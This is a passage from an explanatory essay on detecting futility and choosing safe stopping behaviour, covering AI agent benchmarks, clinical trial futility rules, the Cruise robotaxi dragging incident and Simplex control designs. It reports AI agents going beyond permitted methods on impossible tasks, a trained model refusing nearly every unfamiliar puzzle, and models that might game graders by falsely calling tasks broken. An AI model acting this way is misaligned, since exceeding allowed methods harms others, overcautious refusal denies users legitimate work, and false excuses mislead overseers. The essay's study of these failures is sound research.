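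Splitting the work between two models, one to plan the task and one to carry it out, seemed to help a great deal. The planner therefore had to list the necessary tools before the other model used them. The paper reports that wrongful continuing fell on average from 54.6 to 17.5 percent, but those figures match the rates for one single model and one pair of models. Averaging all the published rates gives a fall from about 49 to 12 percent. Even that may overstate the benefit, because a planner that rejected every task would have a rate of zero.

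Some of the study's figures also contradict each other. The study reports how many of the impossible tasks each model still completed correctly, perhaps from memorised answers, and for all nine models that number equals the number of tasks on which the model continued. Taken literally, this means every attempt at an impossible task succeeded, yet the study also gives cost figures for failed attempts. The rates are reasonable evidence of how often models failed to give the stop signal, but not of how much of their effort was futile.

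Neither study included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos 5 or anything newer. The most recent models in the studies were from the generation of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so current models may do better or worse. The tasks were also short, and an agent that declines to book a flight without a booking tool might behave differently after 30 hours on a problem.

### Training a model to quit

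If training can teach persistence, it should also be able to teach stopping. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Knowing When to Quit* with two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models had to solve Countdown puzzles, in which the goal is to make a target number from a given set of numbers using ordinary arithmetic.

Their method, called CaRL, changes the scores. A correct answer earns 1, an admission of defeat earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, an attempt is worth:

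*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive only when *p* is above one half, so below that point it pays to admit defeat.

New scores alone did not help the smaller model. It almost never admitted failure, so training had almost no examples of this to reinforce. CaRL therefore creates them. Whenever the model gives a wrong answer, CaRL keeps the reasoning but replaces the answer with an admission of failure and a short summary of what the model tried. Training then compares all the versions.

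Suppose the model gets two out of ten attempts right. Each of the eight wrong attempts adds a version that admits defeat, and the average score of the 18 versions is −1/3. Admitting defeat scores 0, which is above average, so it becomes more likely. If the model gets eight out of ten right, the two wrong attempts add two admissions and the average is 1/2. Admitting defeat now scores below average, so it becomes less likely. The model should learn to quit mainly on the puzzles it usually gets wrong.

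The smaller model had trained only on Countdown, so Sudoku was a test of whether the lesson carried over.

| Training | Countdown solved | Countdown failures that were wrong answers | Sudoku solved | Sudoku refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.7% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 10.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.1% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 13.1% |
| Imitation of selected examples | 59.1% | 17.0% | 0% | 95.3% |
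| CaRL | 61.0% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 36.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning scored an admission of defeat no better than a wrong answer. Training this way made the model slightly better at Countdown, but the model almost stopped admitting defeat. This experiment directly supports the explanation that persistence is learned, at least in a small model. CaRL reversed the decline in admissions of defeat with little loss of skill. On two harder tests of mathematics and science, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and answers became 16 and 25 percent shorter.

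The lesson carried over only partly. On Sudoku, 43 percent of the CaRL model's failures were still wrong answers. The larger model learned to quit almost perfectly on Countdown, where wrong answers fell from 79 to 1 percent of its failures, but its success rate on Sudoku dropped from 50.8 to 44.9 percent. Puzzles also have no side effects, and Guan and colleagues did not test agents that could respond to failure by taking over another computer.

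### Quitting too early

The model that had learned by imitation handled Countdown sensibly, but it refused nearly every Sudoku puzzle and solved none, although the original model had solved almost half. It had apparently learned to refuse anything unfamiliar. If the researchers had tested it only on impossible tasks, it would have looked like a great success.

CaRL's break-even point of one half would also be wrong for research. If success is worth *V* and failure costs *C*, an attempt is worthwhile when:

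*p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*)

When *V* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If the value of a proof is 1,000 times the loss from a failed attempt, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent. A model with CaRL's scores would abandon a long-standing conjecture almost at once, and it would usually be right to predict failure. The right threshold depends on the task, so a single fixed reward for stopping will make a model persist too long on some tasks and give up too early on others.

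Models might also learn to call hard tasks broken. Suppose one training task in ten is broken, and the model fails 80 percent of the others. After a failure, the chance that the task was broken is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12 percent, so a model that blamed the task every time would be wrong in about seven cases out of eight. If the grader rewarded that excuse without checking it, the model would soon learn to give the excuse instead of trying. The ExploitGym estimates suggest that even a test's creators can find it hard to say which tasks are impossible.

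Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding a claim that a task is broken only when they know the claim is true. Matched pairs like those of Liu and colleagues would make this possible, because a model that stopped on everything would fail the solvable task in every pair. However, the model may learn to spot only deliberately broken tasks. An admission of defeat is easier to reward honestly, because "I could not solve this, and here is how far I got" makes no claim about the task. A person or a stronger model can then take over from there.

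OpenAI has announced seven measures for reinforcement learning that address the problem indirectly. They include scoring models for unsafe behaviour as well as results, training them to be more honest about uncertainty and failure, making graders harder to exploit, and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run. The list does not include an explicit reward for stopping when that is justified. Penalties for unsafe workarounds would remove much of the benefit of persisting in the wrong way, and honesty training might lead models to admit failure more often. But if stopping still scores no better than failing, training does little to encourage a model to stop while any permitted approach remains, however hopeless.

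Persisting at an impossible task may be acceptable when the permitted methods are harmless. An ExploitGym agent that spent its whole budget on the specified flaw would have wasted computing time and hurt nobody. The damage began when agents went beyond their permitted methods. Training a model to keep working until it reaches that limit, then stop and report, would preserve most of the persistence that mathematical research needs. It would help less with a program like the retrying server client, whose permitted action is itself harmful.

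## How a system can tell that further effort is futile

A program whose permitted actions can do damage, such as the retrying client, has to detect futility before it runs out of things to try. It can check whether the error is shrinking, whether its action still pushes the error the right way, and whether the goal can still be reached. These checks can give different answers. On a very cold night, the undersized furnace makes no progress and can't reach 20°C, but its heat still pushes the temperature in the right direction, and milder weather may let it reach 20°C by noon.

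### Is the error shrinking?

The simplest automatic check is a watchdog timer, a countdown that a program must keep resetting while it runs. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero, and the timer restarts the computer or puts the equipment into a safe state. Spacecraft use a variant that resets with every command from Earth. If no command arrives in time, the software treats the receiver as failed and tries to restore contact, sometimes by switching to backup hardware.

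A watchdog timer detects a program that has frozen, but not one that keeps running without making progress. Amazon's lease manager and Knight's router would presumably have kept resetting such a timer throughout their failures.

A no-progress counter stores the smallest error so far, adds one for every round that fails to beat this record by a set margin, and resets to zero when a round succeeds. With a limit of 20 rounds, it would have stopped Power Peg after about 20 trades per customer order. The margin matters because measurements fluctuate. Even if the true error never changes, 100 randomly fluctuating readings will include about four new record lows after the first reading.

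Steady progress can also be too slow. An error of 10 that falls by 0.1 each round takes 100 rounds to disappear, which is too many if the system has time for only 30. The system therefore needs to divide the remaining error by the recent rate of improvement and compare the result with the time it has left.

Some tasks show no partial progress. Somebody trying 50 keys in a lock still has a locked door after the 49th failure, so a no-progress counter would end the search too early. An error near zero can also be misleading, because the controller may be close to its limit.

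### Does the action still push the right way?

A growing error doesn't prove that the controller's action is harmful, because something else may be increasing the error faster than the controller can reduce it. To find out, the controller can make a small test change and compare its measurements before and after. The rule that Nordberg tested on Swedish tap changers does this, using ordinary steps as the tests.

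Random fluctuations can hide the response. Suppose the test action should move the measurement by half the size of a typical fluctuation. With one reading before the action and one after, the apparent direction will be wrong 36 percent of the time. Averaging 50 readings before and 50 after cuts this to 0.6 percent. An action twice as large needs about a quarter as many readings for the same accuracy, but it does more damage if the direction has reversed.

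Timing causes other mistakes. Someone who turns up the hot tap in a shower and checks the water a second later will conclude that the tap does nothing. Outside events can also coincide with the test. A program selling shares might pause for a minute to see whether the price recovers, just as another large seller arrives. Repeating the test at random times makes such coincidences less likely to mislead.

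A controller with a model of its surroundings can avoid special tests by predicting the result of each normal action and comparing the prediction with what happens. If ten minutes of heating should warm a room by one degree and the room repeatedly cools by half a degree, something is wrong with the heater, the sensor or the model, though the comparison alone doesn't identify which.

Comparing a sensor's actual response to a command with the expected one can expose a dead or reversed sensor, but not one with a constant offset. This check would probably not have stopped MCAS on the Lion Air flight, because the sensor's error was nearly constant and a nose-down command would have changed its reading by roughly the expected amount.

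An action can also move the system in the right direction and still be unable to reach the target. In the earlier model of a power line, the load received 0.8 units of power. If a third of the lines fail, it receives 0.64. The tap changers' next steps raise this to 0.67, which passes a direction test. But 0.67 is the most the remaining lines can deliver, so further steps cannot bring the load back to 0.8.

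### Can the goal still be reached?

Repeated failure is evidence that a task is impossible, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose a task is 90 percent likely to be possible, and that each attempt at a possible task succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. After *n* failures:

chance that the task is possible = 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ/(0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1)

If a task starts with a 90 percent chance of being achievable, and each attempt at an achievable task has an independent 20 percent chance of success, then the chance that the task is achievable falls to about 49 percent after 10 failures and 9 percent after 20. The chance that the next attempt will succeed is a fifth of that, or about 10 percent after 10 failures and 2 percent after 20.

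Both assumptions about the attempts can be wrong. The success rate may be unknown, with an average of 0.2 and low rates more likely than high ones. The table models this case with a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4. Or the attempts may all repeat one method. If the task is possible, that method has a 20 percent chance of being the right one, and if it is the wrong one, every attempt fails.

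| Assumption | Possible after 10 failures | Next attempt succeeds | Possible after 20 failures | Next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, known rate | 49% | 9.8% | 9% | 1.9% |
| Unknown rate, average 0.2 | 72% | 4.8% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Same method every time | 88% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

When the success rate is unknown, a run of failures may mean only that the task is hard. After 20 failures, the task is still probably possible, but another attempt is hardly more likely to succeed than in the first row. When the method never changes, failures after the first add no evidence, so the system should give up the method but not necessarily the goal.

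A failed attempt can also raise the chance that the next one succeeds. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it.

| Drawers searched without success | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
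| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

When someone searches a desk for a letter that may not be there, each empty drawer lowers the chance of finding it at all but raises the chance that it is in the next drawer. A rule that stopped the search when the overall chance fell below 50 percent would leave the last drawer unopened, even though that drawer is more likely to hold the letter than any earlier one was when it was opened.

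*Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher with an endless supply of possible projects, at most one of which can succeed. The projects are equally promising, but their costs rise without limit. If the innovation has a 50 percent chance of existing and half of the projects have failed, the chance that it exists drops to 33 percent, but each remaining project is a third more likely to succeed than it was at the start. Benkert and Letina prove that a researcher who has a good reason to begin should never stop before succeeding. Since the innovation may not exist, the search may last forever.

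They therefore warn outsiders against imposing a deadline on research that seems to have gone on too long. The warning is reasonable when failures actually narrow the remaining possibilities. But the result depends on the researcher doing less and less in each period, at a cost that shrinks towards zero. If staying active had any fixed cost, such as laboratory rent, the search would eventually stop being worthwhile. The model also leaves out harm to anyone else.

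### Futility in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have formal rules for deciding when a trial has become futile. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, separate the likelihood of a negative result from the value of having one. A trial of blood thinners for COVID-19 outpatients stopped because only five of the 558 people who had started treatment had any of the events the trial was counting, too few for a reliable answer. By contrast, a trial of the HIV vaccine AIDSVAX produced a useful negative result when it found an efficacy of only 6 percent. If doctors already use a treatment widely, completing a trial may be worthwhile even if it will probably show that the treatment doesn't work.

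The usual measure of a trial's prospects is conditional power, the chance of a statistically significant benefit at the end, given the results so far. Let *Z* be the present test statistic, which is the estimated benefit divided by its standard error, and let *t* be the fraction of the planned information already collected. If the current trend continues:

conditional power = Φ[(*Z*/√*t* − 1.96)/√(1 − *t*)]

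Here 1.96 is the final threshold for significance, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If a trial is halfway through with *Z* = 0.5 and the current trend continues, the expected final statistic is 0.71. That is 1.25 below the threshold, and the random variation still to come has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the chance of success is about 4 percent.

The chance of success depends heavily on what we assume about future patients. Suppose the planners designed this trial to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the benefit they expected. If the remaining patients benefit by that amount, the chance of success is 51 percent.

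LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib, shows how misleading the current trend can be. In March 2011, with just under half of the planned information collected, conditional power under the current trend was 10 percent. The trial's guideline was to consider stopping below 20 percent, and its monitoring board recommended ending enrolment. The main analysis the next year found a statistically significant benefit. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power at the time of the decision was about 62 percent under the originally expected benefit. The final result was only just significant (p = 0.0435, against the usual limit of 0.05). The two analyses also assessed patients differently, since the interim one used the investigators' assessments and the final one used a central review.

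Ortega‐Villa and colleagues therefore recommend basing the main calculation on the original expectation. If a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit, checking the current trend six times against a 20 percent cutoff lowers that chance to about 69 percent. Constant checking based on the original expectation lowers it only to 87.5 percent. By contrast, *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* suggests considering the current trend once about 30 percent of participants have been recruited and followed up. It also suggests a compromise that uses an optimistic estimate of the benefit, preferably with 60 to 70 percent of the data. However, the results so far may already have made the original expectation unrealistic.

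### The aducanumab trials

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen halted EMERGE and ENGAGE, two large trials of aducanumab for early Alzheimer's disease, after a futility analysis. According to slides presented by Biogen (2019), the trials would count as futile only if conditional power was below 20 percent for both doses in both trials. All four calculations used pooled data from the two trials to predict how the remaining patients would do. EMERGE was trending positive at the time and ENGAGE was not, so pooling lowered the forecast for EMERGE.

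The forecast also assumed that later patients would respond like earlier ones. But Biogen had raised the target dose for many patients in the high-dose groups partway through, and the median total dose in the affected group rose by about a third. The early results therefore predicted the later ones poorly.

Six months after the halt, Biogen announced that its prediction had been wrong, as *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* recounts. In the EMERGE trial, impairment had worsened by 1.74 points on an 18-point scale in patients given placebo and by 1.35 points in those given the high dose, a statistically significant difference. The ENGAGE trial showed no benefit.

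Whether this was a false stop depends on whether the drug works, which is much less clear than the flaws in the forecast. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease* criticises Biogen's reliance on analyses made after the event and notes that an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not consider the benefit proven. Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space*, defend the EMERGE result because it showed significant effects on three secondary measures. They add that stopping for futility tends to make estimated benefits smaller.

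Other futility stops have been less contentious. *A phase III randomized trial of gantenerumab in prodromal Alzheimer’s disease* reports that the trial ended when its predicted chance of success was 6 percent, below the cutoff of 15 percent. Neither dose had done better than placebo.

### Binding and advisory rules

A futility rule can be binding, meaning the trial must stop when it crosses the limit, or advisory, meaning a monitoring board decides whether to stop. A binding rule ends some trials that would have produced a false positive, so the designers can set a slightly easier threshold for success. But if the sponsor ignores the rule and continues, the easier threshold lets through too many false positives.

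The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, generally recommends advisory rules for this reason. It also notes that the decision may depend on safety or other measures of benefit. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues add that continuing may be cheap once every patient has enrolled.

Advisory rules leave more room for error in both directions. The LUME-Lung 2 board followed its rule even though it was only advisory. A board can also persuade itself to continue, and outsiders often can't check its reasoning. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two-thirds of the trials it examined claimed futility without statistical details. Advisory rules also depend on competent people having time to meet. A program that trades thousands of times a minute has no such board, so at least some of its limits must be binding.

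### Proving that a goal is out of reach

Sometimes a system can prove that further effort is futile instead of estimating the probability of success. Suppose a drone's battery lasts for 5 kilometres and any route must have two legs of at least 3 kilometres each. The legs add up to at least 6 kilometres, which contradicts the limit of 5, so no route will work. Farkas' lemma, a theorem used in optimisation, shows that any set of linear constraints with no solution has a weighted sum that produces a contradiction, which anyone can check by arithmetic.

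In planning problems, where a system looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, a proof that the goal is unreachable can use an invariant, a property that no available action can change. If a robot starts on the left bank of a river, its goal is on the right bank and none of its actions crosses water, no plan of any length will succeed. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends the idea to costs, with certificates proving that no plan costs less than a given amount. That is often more useful for a stopping rule, because a goal can be reachable only by plans whose cost exceeds the system's limit.

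Proofs that no plan can succeed can be very hard to find. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that a successful plan is usually short and easy to check by following its steps. A proof that none exists can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Just 50 yes-or-no facts allow more than a quadrillion possible situations. It can be quicker to look for a landmark, something that every successful plan must achieve along the way. If a robot needs a key to open a door and can't get the key, it doesn't have to examine plans for the next room.

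A proof also covers only the situation the model describes. If the robot's map omits a bridge, a flawless proof makes the robot stop when it could still reach its goal. The list of actions limits the proof too. In ExploitGym, showing that an assigned flaw was useless didn't prove that the forbidden methods would fail.

No improvement in these techniques will produce a test that works for every goal. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually halt. Suppose such a tester existed. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the tester to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D halts. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the tester's answer predicts, so a tester that is always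 right can't exist.

A universal futility test would solve the halting problem, which no method can do for every program. Given any program, one could set the goal "reach the point where this program halts" and use the test to determine whether that goal was reachable. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) notes that planning problems are also undecidable in general when they combine separate choices with continuously changing quantities, such as a robot's movements and its battery charge. This means that no method can settle all of them.

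Turing's result doesn't make any particular goal undecidable, and for many goals it is easy to tell whether they can be reached. The result also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states and must eventually halt or repeat itself, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, far too many to check. No general method can determine whether a program will ever finish, but a system with a one-hour budget can run the program for that long and see whether it finishes. Practical stopping rules therefore combine budgets with estimates of the chance of success, and use proofs where they take little computation.

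### False stops and late stops

Any rule based on probabilities will sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late, and the right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let *q* be the chance that the next attempt succeeds and *V* the value of success. Let *c* be the attempt's cost to the system's owner and *h* its expected harm to everyone else. Another attempt is worth making if:

*qV* > *c* + *h*

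In the Bayesian example with independent attempts, *q* starts at 18 percent and falls with each failure. If success is worth 100, the rule gives these limits:

| Cost plus harm per attempt | Failures before stopping | Chance that the task is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4% |
| 2 | 20 | 9% |
| 5 | 15 | 24% |
| 15 | 5 | 75% |
| 20 | 0 (never starts) | 90% |

At a cost of 15, the system gives up on a task that is probably possible. This isn't a false stop, because the system can no longer succeed at an acceptable cost. A single cutoff, such as stopping when the task is less than 10 percent likely to be possible, would let the system continue far too long when attempts are harmful and stop it slightly too soon when they do little harm.

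The limit also depends on whether people can undo the harm. Suppose each attempt costs 1 and has a 1 percent chance of corrupting a database. If the loss is permanent and costs 1,400, the expected harm is 14 per attempt, and the system should stop after five failures. If a backup lets people repair the damage for 100, the expected harm is 1 per attempt, and the system can make 20 attempts.

Under this rule, the system evaluates only the next attempt, which is enough when the prospects get worse with every failure. The rule fails in the search for the letter. If opening a drawer takes effort worth 12 percent of the letter's value, the first drawer isn't worth opening by itself, because it has only a 10 percent chance of holding the letter. But a full search is worthwhile, because it finds the letter 80 percent of the time and involves opening 5.2 drawers on average, which takes effort worth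 about 62 percent of the letter's value. When failures improve the odds of the next attempt, the system has to compare whole plans.

Researchers have measured this trade-off in AI agents, whose ability to spot impossible tasks is uneven. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ended a run as soon as the model predicted it couldn't finish. The rule saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but had the highest rate of false stops, at 6.6 percent. Opus, a Claude model, saved the least and had a false-stop rate of 2.2 percent.

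*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts failure from a model's internal activity, starting in the first round of a task and checking again in later rounds. The user chooses what share of the successful runs to keep. Each check can mistakenly stop runs that would have succeeded, and these losses add up. Three independent checks that each kept 90 percent of the successful runs would together keep only 73 percent, so each has to be more lenient. At a target of 90 percent, the method saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best single check.

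Both studies weigh successes lost by stopping early against wasted computing, which is reasonable when a failed run harms nobody. An agent that can delete files or send money needs a stricter limit, even though it will end more runs that would have succeeded.

A stop can also be hard to undo. If a system can pause, gather more evidence and resume, a mistaken stop only causes a delay, so the system can pause on fairly weak evidence. The aducanumab trials did not have that option, because Biogen's announcement that they were futile could have influenced patients and doctors. The main analysis therefore excluded all data collected after the announcement.

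## What a system should do once it stops

A system's fallback state is the condition it moves to when it stops pursuing its goal. A badly chosen fallback state can do more damage than the original failure. Suppose a furnace can't heat a house to 20°C on a freezing night. If it switches off, the pipes may burst. If it keeps burning at full power, the fuel may run out before morning. It could instead hold the house at 8°C, which would protect the pipes and use much less fuel.

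### Choosing a fallback

A system can safely freeze, or take no further action, when its surroundings will stay safe without it. A program that stops halfway through sorting photographs can leave them as they are until somebody looks. An aircraft in flight cannot freeze, because something has to fly it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. An autopilot that simply disconnects, as Comair's did, leaves the aircraft without a controller until the pilots react.

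Undoing a change works when the earlier state was good and nothing yet depends on the change. A bank's database reverses a half-finished transfer, so money never leaves one account without reaching another. But Knight Capital's technicians undid the wrong change and spread the fault to seven more servers. Undoing also takes time, and conditions may have changed. When a car abandons a lane change, another vehicle may already be in the lane it has just left. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that can drive themselves on motorways, therefore lets the car steer back only if traffic allows.

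A system can also switch to a simpler goal, as a pilot whose engine fails heads for the nearest suitable runway. The system must be able to reach the new goal with the equipment that still works. The new goal needs its own tests for success and futility.

A system with a partial fault can reasonably continue at reduced capacity, provided it can detect what it has lost. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, ranked its cars' faults on five levels, which it described in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

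| Level | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main self-driving system | Slows gradually to a stop, away from places such as intersections |
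| 5 | Total loss of the main self-driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

These levels depend only on what the car can still do, not on what is around it. A fully working car may need to stop at once because somebody is lying in the road.

Asking a person helps if that person has knowledge or authority that the system lacks and can answer before the situation gets worse. The system still needs another fallback while it waits.

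### How a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was crossing an intersection in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit a woman in the crosswalk and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent's analysis, included in the filing, gives this sequence:

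| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car detects a collision but places it at its side instead of its front |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again in order to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because the woman's body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | The car detects mismatched wheel speeds, treats them as a fault and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

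Cruise's software chose its response partly based on where the impact occurred. It would have made an emergency stop if it had identified a frontal collision with the woman, but it classified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over in the outermost lane. It located the impact from its latest tracking of nearby objects. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for this tracking could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane.

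The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it already met the location requirement for pulling over. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the spot, so the car set off again to pull over.

This was a small case of runaway goal-seeking within a safety measure. The success test was wrong, and the software did not recognise that the car's movement was hurting the woman. The car stopped only because a monitor detected the mismatched wheel speeds. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

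The car had evidence that something was wrong. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. If the pull-over had had its own stopping rule, the car could have stopped at the first unexplained resistance, two seconds before it registered the fault. Such a rule would sometimes strand a car whose wheels had only slipped on wet leaves, but that is a minor drawback soon after a collision.

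After stopping, the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should have needed their approval to move because it had just hit something it treated as a possible person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. The woman survived with severe injuries.

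Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pull-overs because people had criticised its cars for stalling and blocking traffic. Koopman also advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned show it in the best possible light. The findings about the second movement are easier to trust than most because they reflect badly on Cruise.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, includes Cruise's statement that an updated car would have remained stationary. The report describes the remedy only as an update to collision detection, so it is unclear whether an updated car would check for harm while pulling over.

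### What a "minimal risk condition" guarantees

Cruise's car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard that defines the vocabulary of automated driving, and means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk doesn't have to be minimal and that the standard isn't presented as covering safety. For example, a car parked across the exit of a fire station could meet the definition.

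In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The drafts used the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". One proposed change recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

The new name is more accurate, but it doesn't define a good stop. In April 2026 comments recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE, the engineering body behind J3016, noted that the draft's reporting rules would not require companies to report a car that reached the condition in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. Companies would presumably have to report an injury as a crash, but if a car stopped somewhere dangerous and nobody hit it, the regulator might never learn of the mistake.

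### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation 157 covers a simpler case, in which the car drives itself with a driver in the seat. It applies on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, at speeds up to 130 km/h. When the system meets a situation it can't handle, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving. It must escalate the request within four seconds.

If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and stops the car in the place that reduces risk most under the circumstances. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

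At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Under the United Nations rule, braking should normally be no harder than 4 metres per second squared, so stopping takes at least another 163 metres. The system must therefore be able to drive safely for about half a kilometre after it requests help. If a problem can be predicted, such as the end of the motorway, the system has to request help early enough to stop before that point even if nobody responds.

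Under Regulation 157, the system switches off at the end of the manoeuvre, and the car must not move again without manual input. A similar lock could have kept Cruise's car still after its first stop. But the regulation might not have covered that stop, because it allows a car to drive off by itself after emergency braking. A robotaxi also has no driver to release the lock, so a remote operator would have to do it.

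### Handing control to a simpler controller

Some systems can hand over to another controller instead of a person. In the Simplex design, a complex controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the system. A decision module checks what the complex controller is about to do and, if necessary, gives control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety limit, from recoverable states, in which the backup can guarantee safety indefinitely. Suppose a cart is moving towards a wall at 4 metres per second and the backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so the cart needs 4 metres to stop. At 3 metres from the wall, the cart has not hit anything, so its state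 is admissible, but the backup can no longer prevent a crash.

The switching test also has to allow for the time between checks. If the module checks twice a second, a cart at top speed can travel 2 metres before the next check, so the module must switch whenever that cart is less than 6 metres from the wall. Switching earlier would also be safe, but it would interrupt the complex controller more often than necessary.

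The system also needs a rule for switching back to the complex controller. If the complex controller regains control as soon as the cart is 6 metres away, it may drive straight back towards the wall, and control will pass back and forth between it and the backup. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup to stabilise the system first, and uses an average dwell time, which permits an occasional quick switch as long as the average time between switches is long enough.

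The guarantee has several conditions. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the backup and the decision module must both run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that disables either one removes the protection. Engineers must also know which states are recoverable. This is easy to calculate for a cart and a wall but much harder for a complicated machine, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies it as a constraint on any safe switching rule.

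*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks safety while the system runs, so the backup does not have to be verified in advance. The researchers prove that the design is safe. In one case study, the design prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

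All these designs need accurate information about the surroundings. Even a verified pull-over controller will drag a pedestrian who is under the car if the software hasn't detected her.

### Waymo's stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting up to 130,000 customers. Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

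The cars already had a rule to treat intersections with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation that they were making the safest choice, and the power cut caused a surge of these requests. Staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

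Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the waiting times, but an example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once in every 100 minutes of driving. Its staff receive 10 requests a minute and can clear 20. A power cut then makes each car ask once every 10 minutes. Staff now receive 100 requests a minute but can still clear only 20, so the backlog grows by 80 a minute.

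The growth slows as cars stall, because a waiting car makes no new requests. After ten minutes about 500 cars are waiting, and the number eventually levels off at 800. Each car then waits 40 minutes for an answer, and staff keep up with new requests only because four-fifths of the fleet is standing still.

Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others. If staff answer the cars' requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to move while it is still stuck behind one that is waiting for an answer. It may be better to free the front car first, even if its request came later.

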